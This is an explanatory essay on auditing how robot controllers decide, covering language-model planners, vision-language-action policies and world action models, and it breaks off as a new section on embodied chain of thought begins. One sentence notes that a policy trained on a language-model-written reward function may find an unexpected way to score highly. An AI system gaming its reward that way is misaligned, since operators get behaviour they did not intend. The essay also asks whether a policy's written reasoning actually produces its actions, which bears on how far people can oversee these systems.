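# Auditing how robots decide: from language-model planners to vision-language-action policies

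## From language-model planners to vision-language-action policies

A robot controller is software that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Since about 2022, engineers have been connecting controllers to large language models (LLMs), the kind of network behind ChatGPT, in two different ways. In the older arrangement, the language model writes a plan in words or code, and separate programs carry out the steps. In the newer one, a single network takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs the motor commands directly. Researchers call this network a vision-language-action (VLA) policy. A policy is a learned function from what a robot observes to what it does next.

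A person can read a language-model planner's plan, but a VLA outputs a list of numbers computed using billions of learned parameters, so the tools for finding out why a robot did something have had to change along with the controllers. An audit uses evidence about how a controller chose its actions to answer a stated question. The auditor has to choose the question first, because evidence that shows which step the robot was attempting may not help determine whether the wording of the instruction affected the motion.

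### One task, four controllers

A robot arm is at a table with a can of soup, a bottle of ketchup, a carton of milk and a basket. Someone types "put the soup in the basket".

Suppose a robot's controller is an LLM planner that receives no images. An object detector gives the language model a written list of what is on the table, and engineers supply a menu of skills they have programmed or trained in advance, such as picking up a named object or placing it somewhere. The model writes "pick up the soup, then place it in the basket", and the robot runs those skills in order. Google's SayCan, from 2022, was an early planner of this kind. An auditor gets a complete record of the steps the robot attempted. But if the detector labels the ketchup as soup, the robot puts ketchup in the basket even though the plan looks correct. The error is in the object list, and the auditor can find it only if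 somebody kept that list.

An image-to-action policy without language is nearly the reverse case. Engineers steer the arm through the task many times by remote control, then train a network to reproduce their motions from the camera images. The best-known example is Diffusion Policy, from 2023. In *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) credit it with helping to establish diffusion (generating motions by gradually removing noise) as a way to learn robot policies. The network has no input for instructions. It moves the soup because that is the task it was trained on. An auditor can compare images with motions, but there is no request the robot could have misunderstood.

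A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also accepts images, and a VLM planner writes its steps from a photograph of the table. Google's PaLM-E, announced in March 2023, had 12 billion parameters and produced commands such as "move the blue block to the left". According to the newsletter Understanding AI, PaLM-E was too large for the robot's onboard computer, so it ran in the cloud, and a smaller model on the robot turned its English commands into motion. In the soup task, a VLM planner no longer uses the detector's list, because the network that writes the plan also identifies the soup. This removes one source of error, but also a place where an auditor could have spotted a mistake.

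Google's RT-2, released in July 2023, was the first model called a VLA. Its designers removed the smaller model and trained the VLM to control the arm directly. Engineers gave it a camera image and a question about what action the robot should take. It returned a line of numbers such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", which the robot converted into a position, a rotation and a gripper opening. The arm moved a few inches, and then the model received the same question with a new image. This cycle repeated perhaps dozens of times per task. The model learned to do this from more than 130,000 demonstrations, which human operators had recorded by driving 13 robots over 17 months.

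In one RT-2 trial, researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near framed photos of celebrities and asked the robot to take it to Taylor Swift, which it did. According to Karol Hausman, then on the RT-2 team, Swift appeared nowhere in the robot data. The network had to connect her name to a face and the face to a movement, but it output none of this as text, whereas PaLM-E would have output at least a sentence for an auditor to read.

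### Inside one inference

π0.5, which the startup Physical Intelligence released in 2025, is a good model on which to follow a single inference, meaning one run of the network from inputs to outputs. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* describes it as open-weight (anyone can download its parameters) and widely used, though the company has more advanced models by now.

The transformer, the architecture behind LLMs and most VLAs, processes only tokens, so every input must first be converted into them. A token is a position in a sequence that carries a vector of numbers. An image encoder cuts each camera frame into square patches and makes one token from each, so a frame of 224 by 224 pixels cut into 14-pixel squares gives 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. The words "put the soup in the basket" add a handful more. The model also receives the joint state, which records the angle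 of each joint and the opening of the gripper. Xu and colleagues report that VLA designers usually pass these few numbers through a small network before combining them with the other inputs.

The tokens then enter the backbone, a VLM of about 3 billion parameters in the π0.5 variant that Physical Intelligence diagrams. A backbone is a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention mixes information between positions, so that the vector at a patch showing the can may pick up something from the word "soup", and a second operation transforms each vector separately. The vector that a layer computes at one token position is an activation. A layer adds its result to the vectors that came in, and does not replace them:

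$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ denotes the vectors at all positions as they enter layer $l$, and $f_l$ what that layer computes. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream is a convenient place to record what the network has computed so far, or to add something and see if the behaviour changes.

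Before it outputs motor commands, π0.5 can generate a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the soup". Physical Intelligence compares this to chain-of-thought inference, in which a language model produces step-by-step text before an answer. The motor commands come from an action expert, a separate set of about 300 million parameters that uses the backbone's computation through shared attention layers. The action expert outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, which in Physical Intelligence's models can contain up to 50 actions.

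The robot usually executes only part of a chunk before taking new images and running the network again. At 50 commands a second, for example, a chunk of 50 covers one second, but the robot might execute only the first ten, which take a fifth of a second, and discard the rest. A log of executed movements therefore usually omits part of each chunk, and to explain a movement, an auditor needs the full chunk and the images it was based on.

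### Action tokens and flow matching

RT-2 and OpenVLA, an open-weight VLA from 2024, produce actions much as a language model produces words. Both divide the range of each action dimension (three for position, three for rotation, one for the gripper) into 256 bins, and each bin has its own token. If the gripper can travel at most 5 cm either way along an axis per action, each bin on that axis is about 0.4 mm wide. The network computes a probability for every bin, picks one, then moves to the next dimension.

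This is slow. The smallest RT-2, with 5 billion parameters, managed about five actions per second by Understanding AI's account, where a robot would ideally receive about 50, and the resulting motion was jerky. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, a paper on training VLAs that have action experts, adds that robots need continuous values and tokens are discrete. Bins do have one attraction for an auditor, which is that the probabilities come free with the action. If the network put 50% on a bin toward the soup and 45% on a bin toward the ketchup, the output itself records a near tie. (Strictly it records a tie between two positions along one axis. Reading it as a tie between two objects takes more work.)

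π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1 use flow matching, which generates all the actions in a chunk together. A chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each can be treated as one point in a 350-dimensional space. The trained network gives a direction of movement at every point in that space, and following these directions from a random starting point leads to a chunk that resembles the demonstrations.

In one training step, the program takes a real chunk $A$ from a demonstration, draws a chunk of random noise $\varepsilon$, picks a time $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

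$$A_\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

The network $v$ receives the blend, the time, and the information $o$ from the images, instruction and joint state. Its target is the direction from the noise to the real chunk, so training reduces the squared error

$$\lVert v(A_\tau, \tau, o) - (A - \varepsilon)\rVert^2.$$

When the robot runs, there is no real chunk to aim at, so the program draws fresh noise and takes a few short steps of size $\delta$ in the direction the network gives: $A_{\tau+\delta} = A_\tau + \delta\, v(A_\tau, \tau, o)$. If one of the 350 numbers starts at −0.6 and reaches 0.2 in ten equal steps, each step adds 0.08.

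Starting from noise helps when demonstrations disagree. If half the operators reached around the milk carton on the left and half on the right, a network that predicted the average motion would drive the arm into the carton. A flow can instead turn some starting noise into the left-hand route and some into the right-hand route. This also makes the policy harder to audit. The same images and instruction can produce different motions when the noise differs, so an exact replay requires the noise too. The policy also doesn't provide a table of probabilities with the action chunk.

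Developers have still favoured diffusion and flow matching for their speed and smoothness. Understanding AI lists Google, Nvidia, Hugging Face, Xiaomi, ByteDance and Agibot among the organisations that have announced VLAs using one of these methods.

### The planner comes back, and video comes in

Some systems still pair a planner with a VLA. Google DeepMind (2025) presented two such models in September: Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a reasoning model, sends a plain-language instruction for each step to Gemini Robotics 1.5, a VLA. Byrne and Xia (2025), in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, explain that the reasoning model can call a VLA or any function that a developer defines. Asked to put the groceries away, the reasoning model might write "put the soup in the basket" and send that line to the VLA. This again provides readable text, but the text covers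 only the choice of step, not how the VLA carries it out.

Google DeepMind has kept this arrangement. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced the company's current VLA, which has the same name, on 10 November. On the model's product page, Google DeepMind pairs it with an embodied reasoning model that does the planning. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes the two models at work in two Mercedes-Benz plants, where humanoid robots sort loose parts into trays. The reasoning model follows the workflow, and the action model moves the arms and hands. The reported success rate is 96%.

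Nvidia has measured how much the planner contributes. Its new model GR00T 2 assembled three kinds of toy from scattered parts in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts when a reasoning model split up the job and tracked progress, and in 71 to 84 without that help, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), a Russian news report. The reasoning model can also mark on the camera image where to grip an object and where to take it, which raised success on short moves from 40% to 92% on one robot and from 30% to 70% on another. These marks are good evidence for an auditor trying to locate an error. If a robot told to pick up the soup grasps the ketchup instead, a mark on the ketchup places the error in the planner, while a mark on the soup places it in the policy. The planner also slows the robot, which waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions in a waste-sorting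 test, as Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots a hacer* (2026) reports.

Code-writing planners have also returned. In *Practice Makes Precise*, an Nvidia post from the same week, Docca (2026) describes "agentic robotics", in which frontier AI agents write code for robots. Nvidia calls this code "interpretable".

GR00T 2 is itself a departure from the VLA. Nvidia calls it a world action model (WAM), a model that predicts future video together with the robot's actions. *EVO-WAM* (2026) writes one inference as

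$$(\hat V, \hat A) \sim p_\theta(V, A \mid h, \ell),$$

where $h$ holds the recent images and the robot's state, $\ell$ is the instruction, $\hat V$ the predicted video (in compressed form) and $\hat A$ the action chunk. An ordinary VLA has the same inputs and only $\hat A$ as output. The appeal lies mostly in the data, since video of people working can teach such a model how objects move: Nvidia trained GR00T 2 on 402,730 hours of video from cameras on people's heads, against 23,500 hours of remotely operated robots.

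Predicted video can be useful to auditors. If a clip shows the gripper closing on the ketchup, someone can stop the arm before it moves. How much the clip reveals about the decision depends on the design. In what *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026) calls predict-then-act designs, the part that chooses the action takes the predicted frames as input, so the video helps determine the motion. Joint designs, such as GR00T 2, produce the video and the action together. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, argues that learning both together can make them more consistent, but this doesn't guarantee that they agree in a given run.

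There may be no predicted video to inspect. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that GR-1, an early model of this kind, learned by predicting future frames but needs to output only actions when it runs, whereas another model, Seer, has to make its prediction every time. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) also treats whether the prediction "must be generated during execution" as a central design choice. An auditor needs to know which kind of model the robot uses before relying on a predicted video.

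Researchers disagree about whether WAMs will displace VLAs. Jim Fan, Nvidia's robotics director, suggested in an April 2026 talk that VLAs were finished. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence thinks that language models and video predictors do much the same thing at different levels of abstraction, and that robots will need many such levels. His company's π0.7 is a hybrid, a VLA that also generates images of what its cameras should show after the next step. Understanding AI predicts that some hybrid will win, and the systems of late 2026 already look like hybrids.

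Outsiders cannot examine all of these models equally well. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a hosted service where customers upload data, fine-tune one of the company's latest models and run it remotely. Customers receive the model's actions but would need further access to see its activations. Google DeepMind has a waitlist for access. Nvidia said it would publish GR00T 2's weights in December 2026. Independent research on internal activations therefore relies on models whose weights are already public, such as OpenVLA and π0.5, and its findings may not apply to the newest systems.

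| Controller | What an auditor can get | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| LLM planner with fixed skills | Object list, plan text, order of skill calls | Why the model preferred this plan; the workings of each skill |
| Image-to-action policy without language | Images, joint states, motions | Everything between image and motion; there is no instruction to vary |
| VLM planner | Photograph and written steps | How the network identified the soup; the motion below each step |
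| VLA with discrete action tokens | Inputs, probability of each bin, activations if the weights are public | Which object or goal the numbers relate to |
| VLA with an action expert | Inputs, full chunk, sometimes a written subtask, activations if the weights are public | How likely other motions were; why this noise led to this motion |
| Planner above a VLA | Instruction for each step, tool calls, marks on images | How the VLA turned the instruction into motion |
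| World action model | Inputs, chunk, predicted video if the model generates one | Whether the action depended on the video |

### The LIBERO test bed

Much of the research on these controllers uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023 in which a robot arm handles household objects. Simulation is useful for auditing because auditors can restart the same scene with one thing changed. One complete attempt at a task, simulated or real, is called a rollout.

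Four LIBERO suites, each with ten tasks, appear repeatedly in the literature. LIBERO-Spatial keeps the objects the same and varies their positions. LIBERO-Object varies the object the robot has to fetch, and one of its ten tasks is close to the soup task. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and layout fixed and varies what the robot has to do with them. LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10, has longer tasks, such as putting two different objects in the basket.

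The four LIBERO suites differ in how well they test whether a policy uses the instruction. LIBERO-Goal pairs one starting scene with ten different instructions, so a policy that ignored the instruction would mostly fail. Where the scene alone is enough to identify the task, the same policy could score well, so a high score there is weak evidence that the instruction had any effect.

### Three grades of evidence

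Suppose the arm has put the ketchup in the basket. The auditor wants to know if the instruction played any part in the choice.

A record of what happened is the lowest grade of evidence. The camera frames, the instruction as the network received it, the action chunks and the executed commands can show that the instruction contained the word "soup" and that the gripper headed for the ketchup from the first chunk on. This rules out some explanations, such as a mistyped instruction, but does not show what the network did with the word.

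A correlation with an internal signal is stronger evidence. Over many rollouts, the auditor might find that activations in some middle layer reliably predict which object the arm is about to grasp. This would show that the information is present in the network, but it may still have no influence on the action, much as a thermometer tracks the heating without controlling it.

An intervention that changes behaviour is the strongest of the three. The auditor changes one thing, keeps everything else fixed, including the starting noise, and checks whether the arm goes somewhere else. Changing an input, such as replacing "soup" with "milk", tests whether the words affect behaviour but shows little about how. To test a particular place inside the network, the auditor can change an activation there.

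In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) went from correlation to intervention on three world action models. They shifted the camera, moved the gripper's starting position or added image noise, then compared activations from disturbed and normal rollouts. A linear boundary separated the two groups well in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, but much less well in LingBot-VA. They predicted from this that pushing activations along the separating direction would work on the first two models and do little for LingBot-VA, and confirmed it by doing so while the models ran. If the push had failed on all three, the separation would still have existed but would not have explained the failures.

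A large enough intervention can put a network into a state it would never reach unaided, and the resulting behaviour may reveal little about the ordinary case. This is less of a concern with an LLM planner, and the experiment is easy to run. When the skills receive only the plan, an auditor can change "soup" to "milk" in one line of text and watch what the arm does.

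## Auditing planners through their plans, scores and logs

An auditor can establish that a plan controls the skills by editing it and watching the arm, but this doesn't show why the planner chose those steps. The early planners worked only with text, and an auditor can often recover part of the reason from their records, sometimes by multiplication alone.

### SayCan's two scores

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a mobile robot a menu of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the apple". For every skill on the menu, SayCan's language model scores how likely the description is as the next step, given the instruction. A second network estimates from the camera image whether the skill would succeed if the robot tried it now. The robot runs the skill with the highest product:

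$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$$

Here $i$ is the instruction, $\ell_\pi$ the description of skill $\pi$, $s$ the current state, and $c_\pi$ the event that the skill succeeds. The program adds the chosen step to the language model's prompt and repeats the process until it chooses "done".

Suppose the milk carton partly hides the soup, and the log of one decision contains these numbers, which are invented for illustration:

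| Skill | Language-model score | Estimated chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the soup | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| Pick up the ketchup | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Pick up the milk | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 |

The robot picks up the ketchup. The language model scored the soup six times higher than the ketchup, but the ketchup's success estimate was nine times higher than the soup's. If the auditor gives all three skills the same success estimate, the robot picks the soup, so the estimates caused the choice. The auditor can also work out how large the error had to be, since the robot would have picked the soup if the soup's estimate had been above 0.15.

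This is a real intervention, done on paper, but it can't go beyond the two numbers, because the log doesn't show why the network gave the soup 0.10. That estimate may have been right, if the arm really couldn't reach the can. The fault would then lie in the rule, which lets a wrong skill outscore the right one because it is easier to carry out.

The team trained some skills by imitation and others by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success), but took every success estimate from the networks trained by reinforcement learning. When an imitation-trained network moved the arm, the logged number was therefore an estimate of a different network's chance of success.

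Because the language model's scores and the success estimates are separate, Ahn and colleagues could sort errors by source. They tried 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, and human raters judged 84% of the plans correct. They attributed 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the success estimates. One group of instructions tested whether the planner accounted for the current situation, such as the robot already holding the can. In this group, 64% of plans were correct and the estimates caused most of the failures, but removing the estimates lowered the share of correct plans to 18%.

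The team also tried letting the language model write each step freely, then matching its words to the nearest skill. This version planned correctly 74% of the time, but it no longer scored the options it rejected, so an auditor could not see which skill came second.

### Programs and feedback text

Code as Policies, a Google system from 2022, has the language model write a program instead of choosing from a menu. For the soup task, the program might be:

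```python
soup = find("soup can")
basket = find("basket")
pick(soup)
place(soup, basket)
```

An auditor can see that this program doesn't check whether the gripper holds the can before the arm moves to the basket. A plan in words would probably not show whether that check happens. The auditor can also rerun the program with a different location for the can and compare the commands it issues. But `find` and `pick` call other software, often trained networks, and the auditor can't learn how that software works by reading the program.

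Some programming errors are easy to catch. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) points out that language models sometimes call motion functions that don't exist, which stops the program. An error is harder to diagnose when the program runs smoothly but the robot fetches the wrong object.

Readable code is also weaker evidence when it doesn't directly control the robot. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) describes systems where a language model writes a reward function and reinforcement learning then trains a policy to score well on it. The auditor can read the reward function, but the policy may have found an unexpected way to get a high score.

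SayCan's planner receives information about the world only through the success estimates used to choose each skill, so it may not detect that a skill has just failed. Inner Monologue, also from 2022, addresses this problem. As Ahn and colleagues describe it, Inner Monologue adds feedback to the prompt as text, which can come from a success detector, a scene describer or a person.

This lets an auditor separate bad planning from bad information. Suppose the gripper missed the can, the detector reported success, and the planner moved on to "place it in the basket". The planner responded sensibly to a false line of text. The auditor has to compare the feedback with the video to find that line. To confirm that it caused the error, the auditor can correct it, rerun the language model from that point and see whether the model retries the grasp.

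### KnowNo and conformal calibration

SayCan acts on its top choice even if the runner-up scores nearly as high. Ren and colleagues designed KnowNo to stop and ask a person in such cases. It uses conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from held-out examples so that, under stated assumptions, an error rate stays within a chosen bound.

Suppose the table now holds a can of tomato soup and a can of chicken soup, and the instruction is still "put the soup in the basket". The language model receives a text description of the scene and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here". It then gives the model all five options as a multiple-choice question and records the probability of each letter. It scores single letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length.

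These probabilities may be badly off, so the engineers first collect $N$ example scenarios and mark the correct option in each. For example $i$, with question $x_i$ and correct option $y_i$, they compute

$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i},$$

where $\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the probability the language model gave to the correct option. A high $\kappa_i$ means that the right answer got a low probability. They sort these scores and take the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$, counting from the smallest, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate they will tolerate. Call it $\hat q$. In a new scenario, every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$ survives. If exactly one does, the robot acts on it, and otherwise it asks for help.

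With 400 examples and a tolerated error rate of 15%, 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so $\hat q$ is the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.92, options with a probability of 0.08 or more survive. Suppose the language model gives the tomato soup 0.55, the chicken soup 0.38 and everything else less than 0.05. Two options survive, and the robot asks which soup the person meant. (The 0.92 and the option probabilities are again invented.)

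The guarantee is that the set of surviving options, $C(x)$, contains the correct one with probability

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 positions in the combined ranking. The probability that it falls among the lowest 341 is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%.

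This argument does not require the language model's probabilities to be accurate. If they are poor, more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. GPT-3.5, for example, was biased towards the letters D and E, but KnowNo still chose a correct plan with it in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%. It asked for help in 86% of trials, compared with 67% when it used Google's PaLM 2.

The probability above averages over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Ren and colleagues wanted an assurance about the set they had, so they tightened the threshold until 99% of possible sets would meet the target. For tasks with several steps, they scored the whole sequence by the lowest probability among its correct steps. If the correct steps had probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, the sequence's score would be 0.3, and a threshold that admits the second step would also admit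 the other two.

A guarantee about options extends to finished tasks only if the text describes everything relevant in the scene, the person answers correctly, and the robot can carry out whatever it proposes. The new scenarios must also resemble the calibration examples, and an auditor should doubt that they do if the robot now works in a different kitchen.

In the kitchen trials, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but the robot completed the task in only 76% of trials because it couldn't always carry out the plan. Without human help, 62% of plans were correct. The robot asked for help in 67% of trials with KnowNo and 81% with a simpler method tuned to give the same planning success. In a longer task, sorting toy food by a person's preferences, KnowNo met its 75% target for correct plans, but somebody had to step in at least once in 92% of trials.

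In an audit of a single decision, the remaining options are useful evidence of which alternatives were still open. If only one option remains, it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 15% error allowance is an average over all scenarios. The errors could all fall on one kind of request, for which the only remaining option is wrong every time despite its high confidence score.

### When planners receive images

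All these checks rely on text between the camera and the planner. PaLM-E has no such text because it takes in the image directly. With a text planner, an auditor who suspects the detector can correct "ketchup" to "soup" in the object list and rerun the language model. The closest equivalent with PaLM-E is to edit the photograph, which also changes shadows, edges and other details the network may respond to.

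VoxPoser, from 2023, plans with a grid of values that an auditor can inspect. Its language model writes code that locates objects and fills a three-dimensional grid of the workspace with values, high where the gripper should go and low around things it should avoid. A motion planner then searches the grid for a good path. In the soup task, the values should peak at the can and dip near the milk. If they peak over the ketchup instead, the error arose before the path search. The auditor can also move the peak, rerun the search and check whether the path moves too.

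Other image-based planners name an object and mark its position with a point or a box. To check the mark, the auditor outlines each object in the exact frame the planner received, either by hand or with separate software, and sees whether the mark lies on the object the plan names.

The motion target needs a check of its own, because the arm may be heading somewhere other than the mark. A target at position $(X, Y, Z)$ relative to the camera, with $Z$ the distance straight ahead, appears in the image at column $u$ and row $v$:

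$$u = f_x\frac{X}{Z} + c_x, \qquad v = f_y\frac{Y}{Z} + c_y$$

The constants $f_x$, $f_y$, $c_x$ and $c_y$ come from calibrating the camera. With a focal length of 600 pixels in both directions and the image centre at (320, 240), a target 10 cm right of the centre line, 5 cm below it and 60 cm away appears at column 420, row 290. If the outline of the soup covers that pixel, the target lies in the right direction but could still be at the wrong distance, since a target twice as far away and twice as far off-centre lands on the same pixel. The auditor needs a depth reading to check the distance.

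Even a mark on the right pixels can mislead an auditor. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had language models steer a four-legged robot towards a table marked with a blue X. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table reflected in a glass door and steered the robot at the door. The pixels it aimed for did show the table, so an auditor would have needed to know the room's layout to spot the mistake.

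### Explanations from a second model

A long run can produce thousands of images and sensor readings, and few people will go through them all. In *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) built RONAR, which uses a language model to turn these records into a commentary. Its inputs are camera images with depth, readings from the robot's joints and wheels, and the state of the task planner.

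RONAR adds up the changes in the image and the joint readings, and selects a key frame when the total passes a threshold or when the planner moves to a new step. It then writes separate summaries of the surroundings, the robot's body and the plan, including which earlier steps succeeded. The language model uses these summaries and its own previous commentary to write the next line, in as much technical detail as the user has asked for.

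The selection can discard the evidence an auditor most wants. At the threshold the team used, it cut an average run from about 1,018 frames to 30, and for 38% of failures it kept no frame within 1.5 seconds of the event.

The team tested RONAR on 70 runs of a household robot doing four chores, such as putting a dirty cup in the sink. Experts had noted when and why each failure happened, and judged the program's explanations against these notes. RONAR explained failures about 11% better than REFLECT, an earlier system of the same kind. Its explanations were 19% better with the joint and planner data than with images alone, and it was 50% better at finding the moment of failure.

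That second comparison suggests that a VLA may be hard to diagnose from video. The household robot followed a hand-built sequence of named steps, with standard navigation software and preset arm poses, so the planner data always included the current step. But a VLA that writes no subtasks doesn't record which step it is on.

In a 24-person study, participants using RONAR's commentary diagnosed failures faster than with the raw video and about as accurately. They also rated the commentary 4.5 out of 5 overall, but the ratings covered how natural, informative and coherent the text was, and a false explanation could score well on all three.

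Such a model describes the robot's behaviour from outside. If the arm grasps the ketchup, a narrator may write that the robot mistook it for soup, but the video would look the same if the robot always reached for the object on the left. Agreement with an expert's note doesn't show which explanation is right if the expert also worked from the recording. To tell them apart, an auditor has to swap the ketchup and the soup and run the robot again.

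Explanations can also come before the robot moves. *RAIDER* (Izquierdo-Badiola, Rizzo and Alenyà, 2025) uses a language model to look for reasons why the next action might fail. The model first matches words in the request to specific objects. It then writes questions, such as whether something is blocking a can or whether the gripper is already full, and calls software tools to answer them. Finally, it outputs a short explanation with its result, which is that the request is ambiguous, that the action isn't feasible, or that it found no problem.

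On 260 simulated household cases, RAIDER detected the issue correctly in 89.3% and explained it correctly in 88.8%. A language model given a description of the whole scene explained 76.2% correctly. However, perception errors hardly affected RAIDER's results, because its tools took their answers from the simulator's records. When the team replaced those tools with a model that answers questions about images, the success rate fell below half in five of eight categories.

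RAIDER's transcript can help an auditor see why an explanation is wrong. In 47.4% of its failures, RAIDER had skipped a necessary check, and the transcript shows which one is missing. In another 26.3%, it had gathered the right facts but drawn the wrong conclusion, for example by failing to recognise that the robot couldn't pick up a chair. Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues assume that each skill handles its own low-level checks, such as whether the arm can follow a path to an object, so RAIDER could approve an action that fails for a reason it never examined.

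### Frontier language models as robot controllers

By 2026, researchers were testing general-purpose language models as robot planners and, in some cases, as direct controllers of the arm. Berman and colleagues tested both roles on simulated kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO. When the models issued each gripper movement directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of tasks.

In one experiment, the team gave the models a cursor that they could move over the camera image to get the name and distance of whatever was beneath it. The cursor raised the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects made little difference. The results suggest that much of the difficulty was in working out exactly where things were, a problem that may not show in a fluent plan.

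In the supervised version, a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each action, and the language model could accept it, edit it or replace it. The team logged how often the language model accepted the proposal unchanged. An auditor can use this log to attribute each movement to one of the two models, although even a tiny edit counted as a departure from the proposal. All the language models did worse as supervisors than MolmoAct did alone. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode good proposals too often.

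A model that accepts most of MolmoAct's proposals could be judging them well or accepting them out of habit. To find out which, Berman and colleagues added three tasks that MolmoAct could not do. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 kept accepting its proposals at about the same rate as before, which points to habit. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 accepted far fewer and got better results than MolmoAct alone. With only 36 trials per model, the size of the difference is uncertain.

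The team also let Claude Opus 4.6 steer a real four-legged robot using a camera image with a crosshair drawn on it. The model recognised a small bin and wrote that it was safe to proceed because the bin was to the left of the crosshair. The bin was in fact directly in front of the robot. The robot caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. The written reasoning helps to locate the error, since it shows that the model identified the object correctly but misjudged its position. However, the reasoning's confident tone gave no indication of whether that judgement was right.

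In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark, to compare four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. They connected the models to the robot through a program called Agent2Act. At each decision, the model outputs an objective, one or more ranked motion targets, gripper commands and a predicted outcome. Agent2Act checks which targets the arm can reach, executes the motion to the highest-ranked of these, and returns a new image with the measured motion.

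Agent2Act records what the model proposed, what command the robot received and what then happened as three separate entries. Comparing them lets an auditor narrow down where an attempt to fetch the soup went wrong:

| What the auditor finds | Where the error probably entered |
|---|---|
| The objective is to grasp the ketchup | The model's reading of the task or scene |
| The objective is to grasp the soup, but the target lies on the ketchup | The model's location of the object |
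| The command differs from the model's first choice of target | Agent2Act's checks, which rejected or adjusted the target |
| The arm did not reach the position in the command | Execution |
| The arm reached it, but the can did not lift | The choice of grasp, or the physical contact |

The model also has to calculate where its first target should appear in the camera image, using the projection described above. An auditor can repeat this calculation from the recorded target. When Huang and colleagues stopped requiring the calculation from GPT-6 Astra, the average number of decisions per task rose from 16.7 to 43.7. The number of successful tasks fell from nine out of ten to eight, but each task ran only once, so the difference is one failure.

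Across the benchmark, which gives credit for completed parts of a task, the four models scored between 86% and 99% on instruction following and between 39% and 47% on general manipulation. The specialised robot policies scored between 63% and 66% on manipulation. Each model attempted each case once, and Gemini ran at a lower reasoning setting than the others, so small differences between models mean little. All four models had a gap between instruction following and manipulation that is much too large for these factors to explain.

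The written record can also help explain that gap. Asked to hold a pot, GPT-6 Astra lined up its grippers poorly. After the researchers added advice on how to grasp the pot, it took hold of both handles and held the pot more steadily. The arms were evidently capable of the better grasp, but the original instruction had not been enough to produce it. All four models scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grip the rim until they ran out of steps.

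An auditor should also ask how much of the log still affected the decision. In four versions of a task that involved putting a block in a box, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time with its past decisions in the prompt and twice without them. Berman and colleagues removed less, keeping the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve, and only one model got significantly worse. If that result holds more widely, a remark from the middle of a long run may have had no effect on what the robot did at the end.

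### Correct plans and failed skills

Agent2Act uses geometry to convert the model's targets into joint movements, so its records are readable almost down to the level of the motors. Most planners hand control to a learned skill much earlier, and the readable record ends there.

SayCan's results show that a robot can often fail at a task even when its plan is correct. Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers and tried 21 requests. Every plan was correct, but the robot completed only a third of the tasks. For plainly worded instructions such as "move the rice chips to the far counter", 93% of plans were correct in both a mock kitchen and a real one. The robot completed 87% of these tasks in the mock kitchen, where its skills had been trained, but only 47% in the real one.

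The team attributed the drawer failures to the manipulation policy, but could learn little more from the plan log. If the log contains "open the drawer" and the video shows the gripper closing beside the handle, the skill may have misjudged where the handle was, or the previous skill may have left the robot in a position unlike any in the current skill's training. The skill may also have responded to the wrong part of its instruction, because SayCan's skills were networks that took in a camera image and an encoded phrase. An auditor could read the phrase but couldn't see how the network used it.

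## Whether a policy's stated reasoning produces its actions

SayCan's log ended at a phrase such as "open the drawer", so an auditor couldn't follow how the skill used it. Some VLA policies seem to solve this problem by generating a reasoning chain, a text about the scene and the next movement, before they act. The same network generates the text and moves the arm, so the chain can describe the task down to individual movements such as "move left".

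A network that writes a chain of reasoning still has the camera images and the instruction when it computes the action. If the chain contains "pick up the soup" and the arm picks up the soup, the text may have guided the arm, or the network may have computed the motion directly from the images and the instruction and produced matching text alongside it.

### Embodied chain of thought

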